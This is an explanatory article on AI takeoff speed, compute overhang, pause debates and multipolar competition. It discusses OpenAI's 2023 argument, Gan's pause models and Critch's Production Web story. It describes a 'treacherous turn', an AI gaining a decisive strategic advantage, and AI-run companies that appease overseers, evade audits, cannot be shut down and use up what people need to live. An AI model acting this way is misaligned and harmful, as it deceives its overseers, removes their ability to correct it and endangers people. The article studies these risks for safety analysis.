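# Gradual AI takeoff and competition among many AI developers

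## The two dangers, and why avoiding one may invite the other

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Many people who study the risks of advanced AI want that period to be gradual, meaning slow enough to respond to and free of large jumps in capability. Researchers could then study dangerous systems before much more dangerous ones existed, and governments could write rules through roughly their usual processes. But a gradual takeoff also gives developers who have fallen behind time to catch up. A dozen companies and several countries might end up with AI of about the same strength, each afraid to be the one that slows down. Some people who fear a sudden jump also fear this outcome, and a plan that reduces one danger can easily increase the other.

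### Arrival, speed and jumps

In this field, "timelines" refers to how long it will be until human-level AI exists, and "takeoff speed" refers to how fast AI improves afterwards. Forecasters' timelines have shortened a good deal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing trends centred on the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than a survey from the year before, and some heads of leading AI companies expected human-level AI within one to four years. These dates don't determine how quickly AI would improve after arrival, and Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of capability gain as a separate point of disagreement.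 Someone can consistently expect human-level AI in 2045 and a week-long takeoff, or human-level AI in 2028 and a takeoff lasting twenty years.

"Slow" is also ambiguous, because people use it for very different timescales. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". On his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. An economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore bring faster world economic growth than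 any in history, and Bostrom might well have called it moderate.

Speed is also different from continuity. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who expects AI to take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to doing all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines progress as discontinuous if capability, or the rate at which it grows, jumps suddenly. Takeoff can be fast without such a jump if growth follows one very steep curve.

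Bostrom's own model of takeoff shows how this can happen. He wrote the rate of change in a system's intelligence as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is "optimization power" (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) and R is "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). Suppose outside effort stays at a constant level c, and the system doubles in capability every 18 months. Then recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI. Eventually the system contributes as much to its own improvement as people do, which Bostrom calls the crossover. Effort is now c + I, so dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and I becomes infinite in the equation 18 months after the crossover, although physical limits would intervene before then. The curve has no jumps before the end, so anyone who plotted it month by month would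 see a smooth line but still have very little time.

Bostrom meant this as an illustration, and its result depends mostly on its assumptions. Katja Grace laid out his argument for a fairly quick takeoff in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for an online reading group, and said she did not think it held. The step she found most controversial was the claim that the system would reach the crossover at all. In her example, if Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time, which is only a weak feedback loop. The feedback becomes explosive only when a developer's AI does most of the work that goes into the next AI.

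### The danger of a sudden jump

Some people worry that a sudden jump in AI capabilities would happen too fast for safety research, or any institution that might control the result, to keep up. An overhang could cause such a jump. Bostrom uses "hardware overhang" to mean that when somebody writes human-level software, enough computing power already exists to run vast numbers of copies of it at great speed. The broader term "compute overhang" means any computing power beyond what AI development currently uses that somebody could suddenly apply. OpenAI argued in 2023 for building AI early, partly to keep this surplus small.

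Bostrom thought there might also be a content overhang, because once a machine could read as well as a person, it could absorb whole libraries in weeks. A commenter under the notes in *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a machine would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level, and why its makers would have left cheap and useful hardware idle. Language models have since developed much as the commenter expected, with companies training them on a large part of the public internet when they were still far below human level, and on as many chips as the companies could get. This makes an overhang less likely in ordinary commercial development, but it is much weaker evidence against one in cases where something holds developers back while the chip factories keep running.

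Christiano had a more general reason to doubt that there would be a jump. He argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build slightly worse AI, which will already be transforming the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a much more abrupt transition, called this inference invalid because a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have almost none of the impact. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

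Christiano had anticipated the argument from chimpanzees. Evolution did not select for usefulness, he wrote, whereas AI developers will optimise for it, and the things engineers optimise for tend to improve steadily. Yudkowsky thought this was an argument from ignorance. The difference shows that AI *might* progress smoothly, but natural selection still found a modest design change that opened up an enormous range of abilities, and engineers could find one too. He also objected to measuring AI progress by economic output, because regulation and bureaucracy could keep middling AI out of most of the economy, so that world output stayed on trend until an AI arrived that could bypass them.

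The main question is whether usefulness rises roughly in step with the underlying technology. If it does, steady investment should produce a fairly steady takeoff. If Yudkowsky is right, usefulness can jump even when investment grows smoothly, and no investment schedule can rule that out.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued that people should want a gradual takeoff, if one is available, in an early post for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. They counted a takeoff of years or decades as slow and one of months or less as fast. They argued that safety research is limited because nobody knows quite what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have time to work with a much better idea of what they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also spread, perhaps to the level of concern about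 climate change or beyond, and the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord reconsidered brain-like AI designs, which safety researchers usually dislike because they are hard to understand. A system that its makers find hard to understand may also be bad at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

The multipliers are guesses, and the one for public concern looks especially shaky. Christiano had also predicted that everyone would probably be "freaking out" before very powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky, writing during the Covid pandemic, answered that governments had reacted to Covid at their own leisurely pace and were not even discussing the measures that alarmed outsiders would have taken at once. A slow takeoff provides time for a good response but doesn't guarantee one.

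### The danger of many near equals

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave another reason to favour a slow takeoff, and this reason is where the conflict between the two dangers begins. They wrote that a slow takeoff seems more likely to lead to a highly multipolar scenario, in which several actors have comparable AI and none can overrule the rest. Companies developing the technology commercially would probably license copies of it, and competitors would have time to catch up with their own alternatives.

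How much time they need depends on the gap between the leader, which is the most capable developer or country, and the follower, which is the one closest behind it. The follower's catch-up time is how long it would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Some of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which means learning from the leader's ideas and models through publication, imitation or theft. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the nearest rival had trailed by between about a month and about five years. If AI lags are similar, a takeoff that lasts a weekend would be over before the follower had begun its own, while one that lasts a decade would leave time for several developers to go through it together.

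Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether a multipolar world would be good overall, but they saw real advantages in it. In the short term it would probably preserve more of the existing balance of power, which gives people more time to work on safety. It is also less exposed to a failure in any one system, including a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. The draft paper *The Polarity Problem* goes further, claiming that several superintelligences are likely to be safer for humanity than one, because people are less likely to lose their power altogether. *Superintelligence 27*, the reading-group notes on a later chapter of Bostrom's book, likewise says that a slower takeoff makes a multipolar outcome more likely, but adds that this "seems bad", even though a slower takeoff may lead to better control.

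Competition among many developers could be bad because it puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A company that spends three months testing a model loses three months to a rival that skips the tests. A company with a two-year lead would still be ahead after that delay, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind and may stop being one of the companies that matter. This is an example of competitive selection, the process by which actors that grow or win faster come to make up more of the world, whether or not anyone wants that.

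*Superintelligence 17*, Grace's notes on Bostrom's chapter about multipolar scenarios, describes a world with little regulation and strong property rights, where cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrive quickly. Wages fall to about what the machine costs, which may be less than a person needs to live on, and owners of capital receive all the income. If newly created digital minds can draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until the resources run short, because the minds most inclined to copy themselves become the most common. This can happen without anyone wanting it. The population problem goes away, however, if new minds get their resources from whoever created them, and redistribution could support people who own nothing. The Production Web, Andrew Critch's story of automated companies that crowd people out, describes a similar pressure on firms.

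Bostrom calls the alternative to a multipolar world a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could stop arms races and change which traits succeed, blocking evolutionary paths that lead to terrible outcomes. The definition covers a democratic world republic as well as a dictator or an all-powerful machine, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers reward one another for keeping it. A treaty with strong enough enforcement could therefore perform some of a singleton's functions without conquest.

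Optimists and pessimists about multipolar worlds may both be right, since they are partly talking about different periods. A balance of power is most useful early, when any single system might fail. Selection needs time to work, so its effects get worse the longer the balance lasts.

### The conflict in four premises

Together, these considerations form an argument that a gradual takeoff, despite its advantages, leads to the second danger. A gradual takeoff can avoid that danger only if the argument fails at one of four points.

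1. *A gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one.* People can see a danger before it reaches full size and can correct some of their mistakes. OpenAI's 2023 case for building AI early depends on this premise and adds a claim about how to get a gradual takeoff, namely by starting soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* has the same proposal for its title.

2. *A gradual takeoff leaves more actors with comparable AI.* This is a tendency, and Bostrom himself described an exception. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and one project starts six months ahead of the next. The leader finishes three months before its rival even reaches the crossover. It might then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The premise faces its hardest test when one developer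 pulls ahead during a gradual takeoff. It faces another when one country slows down while its rival continues, since catch-up time and diffusion then determine how long any lead survives.

3. *Comparable actors compete.* They might agree on limits instead, if each could check that the others were keeping to them. A verified pause between the United States and China would test this between governments, and the speed limits that AI companies proposed for themselves in late 2026 test it between firms. Both are kinds of pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed at which frontier AI capability advances.

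4. *Competition selects against what people value.* Critch's Production Web shows one way in which it could happen. A story can't show that it is likely, and competition between companies has also given people cheap food and good telephones. The premise needs the general argument about selection, which has to explain why AI systems that serve people would lose ground to AI systems that don't.

A fast takeoff won by one project would avoid the second danger but bring the first in full. Bostrom thought in 2014 that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and that a fast one would almost certainly be over before a second project had started. Whoever controlled the winning system, or the system itself, could then suppress rivals and end the competition. People would have no time to correct anything during the takeoff and would have to rely on earlier preparations. Power would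 also be extraordinarily concentrated. Bostrom pointed out that when one state among many turns bad, people can emigrate, neighbours can intervene, and more successful societies can serve as a model for reform. None of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton, a single power in control of the world, and surveillance might keep it in place for good. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that technical safety researchers should concentrate on the possibility of a fast takeoff, because so little other work would get done in time, while anyone who can influence how AI develops should push towards a slow one.

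## OpenAI's 2023 case for building AI early

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that the world would probably be safer if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived soon. He made the argument in a few lines of his essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, using AGI to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. AGI might come soon or much later, and the takeoff might be slow or fast, which makes four combinations. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI arriving soon with a slow takeoff.

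He preferred short timelines because he thought developers would find it easier to coordinate and takeoff would probably be slower, since there would be less of a compute overhang. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

Most of the essay is about the benefits of a gradual transition. OpenAI planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that people could get used to them and governments could write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. The company wanted to avoid situations in which developers have only one chance to get something right. But it expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly, and it thought leading developers might have to slow down together at critical moments, perhaps by limiting growth in the compute used for new models. In another 2023 essay, Altman and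 his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability, an idea Altman and Brockman returned to in 2026.

The plan was to go fast at first and slow down later. Altman wrote one sentence on why starting fast would help, and other people had to fill in the reasoning.

### The argument step by step

Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz published the fullest reconstruction of the argument later in 2023. Neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted it, but they wanted to state it well enough that Altman would recognise it as his own. They took "slow" to mean both slow and continuous because that makes the case stronger.

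The first step in OpenAI's case is that a gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one. The usual reason is that it leaves more time to respond, but OpenAI also had a more technical one. Researchers will probably use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, for instance by using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This works only if the two generations are fairly close in ability. Continuity therefore matters even if takeoff is quick, because a large jump would leave researchers with assistants much weaker than the system they were trying to control.

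The second step is that a gradual takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Hadshar and Lintz agreed that a slow takeoff after long timelines would be even better, because people would have more time to prepare, but they doubted that this combination would remain available. In 2023 there were only a handful of frontier companies, all of them Western, and most said they took AI risk seriously. AI development also needed so much compute that outsiders could easily see who was doing it. With time, new companies might catch up or split off from the old ones, Chinese developers might reach the frontier, and the newcomers might be less careful.

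The overhang might also grow, because chip technology could suddenly improve or investors could suddenly put up much more money. Regulation could have the same effect. If a government banned large training runs for some years while chips kept improving, developers would have a lot of spare computing power when the ban ended.

The argument also needs a third step, that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Otherwise the time people lose by starting early could outweigh what they gain from a slower takeoff. Hadshar and Lintz named three kinds of work that go better later. Safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them. Governments usually regulate in response to something, so they get more done once powerful systems are in use. Ordinary people learn to live with AI and protect themselves from it mostly by encountering it.

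Paul Christiano put rough numbers on this trade in an online exchange the same year. He guessed that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the whole timeline forward by only about half a year, because hardware, investment and training new researchers also take time. Developers who speed up therefore lose a year now and gain half a year later, which breaks even if later time is twice as valuable. Christiano thought later time was much more valuable, and that most safety work at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe. Even so, he thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

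Hadshar and Lintz were least sure of the last step, that people could get through a short timeline and a slow takeoff safely. They supposed that companies would slow down once tests showed that a system was dangerous, and that AI assistants could do much of the alignment research. The second supposition depends on alignment research being much easier to check than to do, and on narrow, fairly harmless systems being good enough to do the research.

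If all four steps hold, a leading company should perhaps use up whatever overhang exists, even though this brings AGI closer. It should perhaps also release its systems, because if it holds them back, a rival may release something similar later and the public will face a bigger jump in capability. A reader objected that no company can choose a slow takeoff, since takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. Hadshar and Lintz accepted this and agreed that companies probably control timelines more directly than takeoff speed. The plan would therefore bring AGI closer but might not slow takeoff.

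### Whether an early start keeps the leaders few

Hadshar and Lintz conceded that a gradual takeoff would probably involve more actors and spread powerful models more widely than a sudden jump by one company. They argued that short timelines partly offset this, because if AGI comes soon, the leaders will probably still be the few Western companies that led in 2023, which could coordinate on safety more easily than their successors.

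Three years later, the reply looks half right. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) based a model of AI regulation on judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's worked example had three frontier companies, so the number of leaders had stayed small. But the group also put the leading country only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Hadshar and Lintz had expected coordination between Western and Chinese companies to be harder than among Western ones, and by 2026 anyone planning a joint slowdown had to allow for a foreign rival less than a year behind.

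It is also hard to bring AGI forward without attracting competitors. Hadshar and Lintz's own list of things that would bring in more companies began with stronger commercial incentives, and ChatGPT showed those incentives more clearly than anything else did. One reader of Altman's essay accepted that short timelines might help coordination in principle, but thought ChatGPT's release had both shortened timelines and made coordination worse.

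The bigger problem is that the reply covers only the time before takeoff. Altman wanted a long takeoff, and followers can catch up during one just as they can before it. Having few leaders doesn't prevent competition either, because three equally strong companies can each be afraid to slow down. Short timelines may help by making an agreement between them easier to reach, but they don't guarantee one.

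Some people drew the opposite policy conclusion from the same worry. They opposed limits on compute because they thought limits would let more companies reach the frontier. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, accepted that this was a drawback but thought people exaggerated it. Gloor argued that high compute costs would still keep most newcomers out and that export controls had already strengthened the American lead. Under some caps, the leading companies would also keep models that nobody else could legally train for several years.

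### The overhang in numbers

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a second paper by the same economist, contains a formula that can be used to calculate how much a pause would speed up the takeoff that follows it. Gan derived the formula to find how long a country would need if it secretly broke an agreement to pause, but it works equally well for a developer that waits openly and then restarts at full speed.

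In this model takeoff runs from AI that fully automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a pause it lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute gives twice the speed. Research speed therefore doubles every 12 months from compute growth alone. If everyone pauses for d months at the start, the takeoff afterwards lasts

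T = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) e^(−γd)]

where Δ is the 18 months that takeoff would have lasted and γ is the growth rate of research speed, which is ln 2 / 12 a month.

The formula assumes that takeoff requires a fixed amount of research, measured here in months of work at the starting speed. Because research speeds up along the way, 18 calendar months contain about 31.7 months of work. A developer that has waited a year starts at twice the speed and keeps accelerating, so it does the same work in 11.2 calendar months. AI also helps more with research as it improves, by a factor of ten over the whole takeoff in Gan's scenario. This help depends on how capable the AI is, not on the date, so it is the same with or without a pause and doesn't affect the comparison.

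| Pause | Takeoff after the pause | Delay to the end of takeoff | Time spent in the upper half of the capability range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | – | 2.9 months |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 1.4 months |

A 12-month pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by only about five months, because the takeoff becomes almost seven months shorter. Altman's argument depends on this trade-off, and the rate is close to Christiano's guess. The 12-month pause is worthwhile if a month of takeoff is worth less than about 1.8 months of pause. For a two-year pause, the threshold is about 2.1 months. The same arithmetic weakens the hope of keeping the number of leading developers small, since skipping the 12-month pause gives others only about five months less to catch up.

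The last column is less favourable to Altman. In this model, capability rises slowly at first and very steeply at the end, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range. Developers get through that half in about three months at full speed and in about two after a 12-month pause. Nearly all the time they lose comes from the earlier, safer part of takeoff. Someone who cares mainly about time spent with the most powerful systems would lose less than one month of that time by waiting a year.

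That year would also be more useful than the time Altman was thinking about in 2023. Researchers would already have AI that can do all of a software engineer's work, so they could run many of the experiments that Hadshar and Lintz hoped to run during takeoff.

All these numbers depend on untested assumptions. The 18-month figure is a forecaster's judgment. A longer takeoff would strengthen the overhang argument, because a year's pause would shrink a 36-month takeoff to 26 months, so it would end only two months later than it would have without the pause. In the model, all capability research also stops during the pause. A weaker rule that banned only the largest training runs would let people keep finding better algorithms, and developers would restart with those as well as more chips.

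The most important assumption is that chip stocks keep growing at their previous rate during the pause. If they stopped growing, takeoff would still last 18 months after the pause, and a year's pause would delay everything by a year. If compute doubled once during the year instead of twice, takeoff would last 14.4 months.

A shorter takeoff isn't necessarily more dangerous, either. Gan's paper on risk ceilings separates two kinds of danger. Using a system of a given strength adds risk every month, while moving to a stronger system adds risk that depends on how far capability rises, however long that takes. Under these assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it, because developers wait while their AI is still fairly harmless and then spend less time with the dangerous versions.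 A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the system in use during the pause is already dangerous.

People who worry about overhang would reject the assumption about the second kind of danger, because they think a step up in capability is riskier when developers take it in a hurry. Gan agrees that if they are right, a rushed restart could add risk. We can use the formula to calculate how much faster takeoff would go, but not to determine whether hurrying makes each step riskier.

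### Two meanings of overhang, and Altman's chips

Going fast in 2023 would not necessarily reduce an overhang, even if a pause would create one. Gloor's objection depends on how much money developers are willing to spend. He divided the growth of training runs into two phases. In the first, the largest runs grow because chips improve and companies spend more each time. The second begins when the leading company is spending as much as it is willing to, after which its runs grow mostly because chips get cheaper.

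Faster AI progress now can slow later progress only if transformative AI arrives in the second phase. If it arrives in the first, developers will still have plenty of room to increase their spending, so faster progress now mainly makes it arrive sooner. Altman's argument therefore works only if AGI comes soon, but after spending has stopped climbing. In 2023, spending could still grow a great deal. By one estimate from that April, the final training run of a leading language model used about $40 million of compute, while the largest technology companies were worth around a trillion dollars.

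Gloor saw two ways to defend Altman's position. One was to be confident that transformative AI was far enough away, but he thought nobody was entitled to that confidence. The other was to accept a worse outcome if AI came early in exchange for a better one if it came late. He was sceptical of this too, because slowing down too late may be impossible to correct, while slowing down too early might still turn out fine.

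The word "overhang" in Altman's essay puzzled readers for a related reason. Some used it to mean how much developers could scale up if they chose to. In that sense, short timelines go with a *large* overhang, because AGI would arrive while companies were still spending a small part of what they could. Others used it to mean the gap between the compute the first AGI needs and the much smaller amount a more efficient design would need. In that sense, short timelines go with a *small* overhang, because early builders would have to work near the limit of the available hardware and could not immediately run vast numbers of copies of the first AGI. Altman probably meant something like the second. If so, his argument is coherent, but it assumes the first AGI will strain the world's supply of chips.

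A year later, Altman's plans seemed to conflict with this argument. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising as much as $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that this would add to what Altman had warned about. Lovely didn't expect him to raise the full sum, but thought that even one per cent of it would nearly double the world's yearly spending on chipmaking equipment.

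In the discussion under Lovely's article, a commenter who worked on AI chips offered the only real defence, arguing that the danger lies in chips that pile up unused. If every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, the commenter said, developers find out at once what it makes possible, and capability rises steadily. Another commenter objected that if the supply of chips holds AI back, it also keeps takeoff slow, so anyone who wants a slow takeoff should leave that limit alone and speed up everything else.

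Gan's growth law supports the second commenter. If every chip is always in use but the chip supply grows fast enough to double compute every three months instead of every six, a takeoff that begins at the same speed lasts about 13 months instead of 18. The chip worker is right that there is no sudden jump, but takeoff is still considerably faster.

Several commenters concluded that the overhang argument had always been an excuse. Others thought Altman might value faster progress for the good it could do people alive today. His motives don't affect whether the argument is sound, but they do matter for the last part of the plan, in which companies that have gone fast choose to slow down when slowing down matters. Lovely later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

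### The debate over a pause

In 2023, the overhang argument was also used to object to pausing AI. Katja Grace had laid the groundwork for that debate in December 2022 with AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She wrote that people who fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity can try to build a safer one first, but can also try to stop anyone from building such machines. She thought that people who worried about AI had dismissed the second option too quickly, and she disputed their reasons, for instance that criticism would discourage only the careful companies and let reckless ones build AI first, and that nobody could coordinate the whole world. The point about reckless companies resembles Hadshar and Lintz's later worry that less careful developers might replace the leaders of 2023.

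The following September, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause, Belrose (2023) made the overhang central to the case against one in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She believed that slow takeoff was the default and that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from fast takeoffs, so anything that made a fast takeoff more likely had to bring very large benefits. Most pause proposals would have stopped work on AI software but not on chips, which have too many other uses. The price-performance of graphics chips had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause, and all of it would be available on the day the pause ended.

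Belrose's growth rate is much lower than Gan's. Gan's six-month doubling time gives five doublings in two and a half years, and better chips account for only one of them. The other four have to come mainly from companies buying more chips. If buyers stopped increasing their spending during a 12-month pause and only price-performance improved, the takeoff afterwards would last about 16.5 months instead of 18. Better hardware is a serious problem for the very long pauses in Belrose's examples but a small one for a one-year pause. Over a year or two, most of the overhang depends on whether companies keep buying more chips.

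*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that goes into frontier AI, including chips, new algorithms and the skilled teams that run large training projects. Many of these depend on earlier steps that take time, so developers couldn't make up all the lost ground as soon as a pause ended. A commenter on the piece thought this effect would be weak for years, because companies had already committed to spending on hardware and there was still plenty to do with existing models, for example in robotics. The commenter expected that fewer people would enter the field only if a pause lasted at least five years and everyone expected it to continue.

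The commenter is probably closer to the truth about a short pause. Companies would still want chips to serve their customers, and they could often use the same chips for research. A company that expected the pause to end might buy extra chips to prepare for its end. Gan takes compute growth as given and acknowledges this as a limitation, so his 11.2 months is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

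There is little historical evidence on whether delaying a technology creates an overhang. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for past parallels to a five-year ban on AI progress that ends all at once, with hardware improving throughout, and found none. This counts somewhat against the idea that overhangs are a common result of delay. But governments have rarely stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, so there may have been few chances to see one.

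Belrose accepted that governments could reduce the jump by lifting a pause gradually. She didn't think this would fully solve the problem, because the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster during the phase-out than without a pause. She also doubted that politicians would stick to a careful schedule. A commenter on her essay agreed that pausing and then removing every limit would make a fast takeoff more likely, but denied that anyone was proposing that. The two disagreed mostly about whether governments would end a pause sensibly.

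Her other main argument was that safety research needs strong models to work on. She wrote that before GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and their theories later proved of little help. She expected another unproductive period if a pause limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Gloor agreed that GPT-3 had made a big difference to alignment research, but thought that by 2023 this was a weaker reason to go faster, because researchers now had capable models to experiment on and still had plenty to learn from them.

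Belrose also expected that any real pause would cover only some countries, and that research would move to the others. This partly weakens her point about overhang, because a large worldwide overhang requires a pause that nearly everyone keeps and that then ends badly. If foreign developers use new chips as they come out, the chips don't sit idle, and the world's most capable AI keeps improving fairly steadily. The danger then is that a rival catches up with the countries that paused.

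### Using surplus compute without a jump

Almost everyone in these debates took it for granted that developers would use spare compute to go faster. Gan's work on risk ceilings shows that they needn't. Let x₀ be the share of its compute that a company would normally give to capability research, K(u) its compute after u months, and G the growth rate of compute. A company that starts τ months late can then choose a smaller share, so that

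x₀e^(−Gτ) · K(τ + u) = x₀ · K(u)

The left and right sides are the research compute, u months into takeoff, of the late company and of a company that started on time. The two are equal, so the late company goes through what Gan calls a replay, passing every milestone exactly τ months after the other would have.

In his scenario, a company normally gives half its compute to capability research. Compute quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with one eighth of its compute. Takeoff then lasts 18 months, as it would have without the pause, and three eighths of the company's compute is free for something else. If the company chooses to use half of the same chips instead, takeoff lasts 11.2 months.

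The spare compute could make takeoff much safer. In one version of Gan's plan, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research. It then replays the original schedule with one eighth of its compute and uses the rest for safety, so customers get nothing until month 30. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 2% if safety research is as productive as Gan's scenario supposes, and to 8% if it is about 30% less productive. A version that takes less from customers starts with 7.5 months of safety research and keeps about 39% of compute for them during the replay. The risk is then 8% at the supposed productivity, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the finding that risk falls is more reliable than the estimates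 of how far it falls.

The same model can be used to test Hadshar and Lintz's claim that later time is worth more. If a month of safety research is equally useful throughout takeoff, the best time for a 12-month pause is the very beginning, which cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If instead safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the beginning no longer applies by then, the best time is about month nine. A pause then cuts the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Later time can be worth more, but in this example choosing the best moment makes much less difference than pausing at all.

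But a company has to be willing to replay, and competition makes that difficult. Suppose two equal companies come out of a 12-month pause together. One gives an eighth of its compute to capability research and the other gives half. The second finishes nearly seven months earlier, and if the first expects this, it has a strong reason to give half too. Gan leaves this contest out of his model. He assumes the company follows the rule, and he represents the rival only as a fixed 12-month limit on delay.

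An overhang therefore becomes a jump when someone chooses to use it to go faster, most likely because they fear a competitor. Governments that wanted a pause without a jump would also need a rule for the months after it, such as a limit on the share of compute used for capability research. Inspectors can probably tell whether a data centre is training models or serving customers. They would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research, and a company in a hurry could label its capability research as safety research.

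## Andrew Critch's story of automated companies that crowd people out

Two equally strong companies that come out of a pause together may both rush because each expects the other to. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagined the same pressure acting on every company in the economy. His main story, which he called the Production Web, ends with humanity dying out, although nobody intends this and no single AI system seizes power.

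### How the Production Web forms

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several technology companies use it to build management software, which analyzes a firm's cash flow, workflows and office relationships to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them and handle most conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that make little use of it fall behind.

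The most automated companies also negotiate faster and handle more deals, so they trade more and more with each other. This starts in materials, property, construction and utilities. They are joined by a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. Eventually these companies can supply one another with everything they need. One of them then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers with machines and given the departing workers generous payoffs.

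Each company roughly maximises production in its own industry. Its actual objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters, which developers tuned early in the boom to produce good business results. People get plenty of cheap goods. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. A legal case is also hard to bring, because courts judge monopolies largely by their effect on consumers, who are doing very well.

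People eventually agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies have well-defended facilities that supply everyone's basic needs, and nobody can shut them down. The companies also no longer need to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

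### Why the ending stays the same

Critch told three versions of the slow story. The one above is version 1a. In version 1b, coding software replaces engineers first, and one of the automated companies later develops the management software.

In version 1c, banks and governments resist more. Some banks keep pace by automating themselves, so the payment records survive. Governments demand regular reports on the companies' spending and how it will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to loosen theirs too or lose importance. Some people ask officials to shut the companies down, but officials can't find a way to do this without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

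All three versions end the same way because companies in each one automate to keep up with competitors. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep walking and that person hurries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because people at the front and back can swap places and the group will still get there.

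Critch thought that a process this robust probably has a control loop that corrects deviations. In the Production Web, that loop is competition. Suppose one company's owners give it an AI that would never harm anyone, and this makes the company a little slower. Faster companies take its customers, and the economy keeps automating. The same thing happens if a court closes the company.

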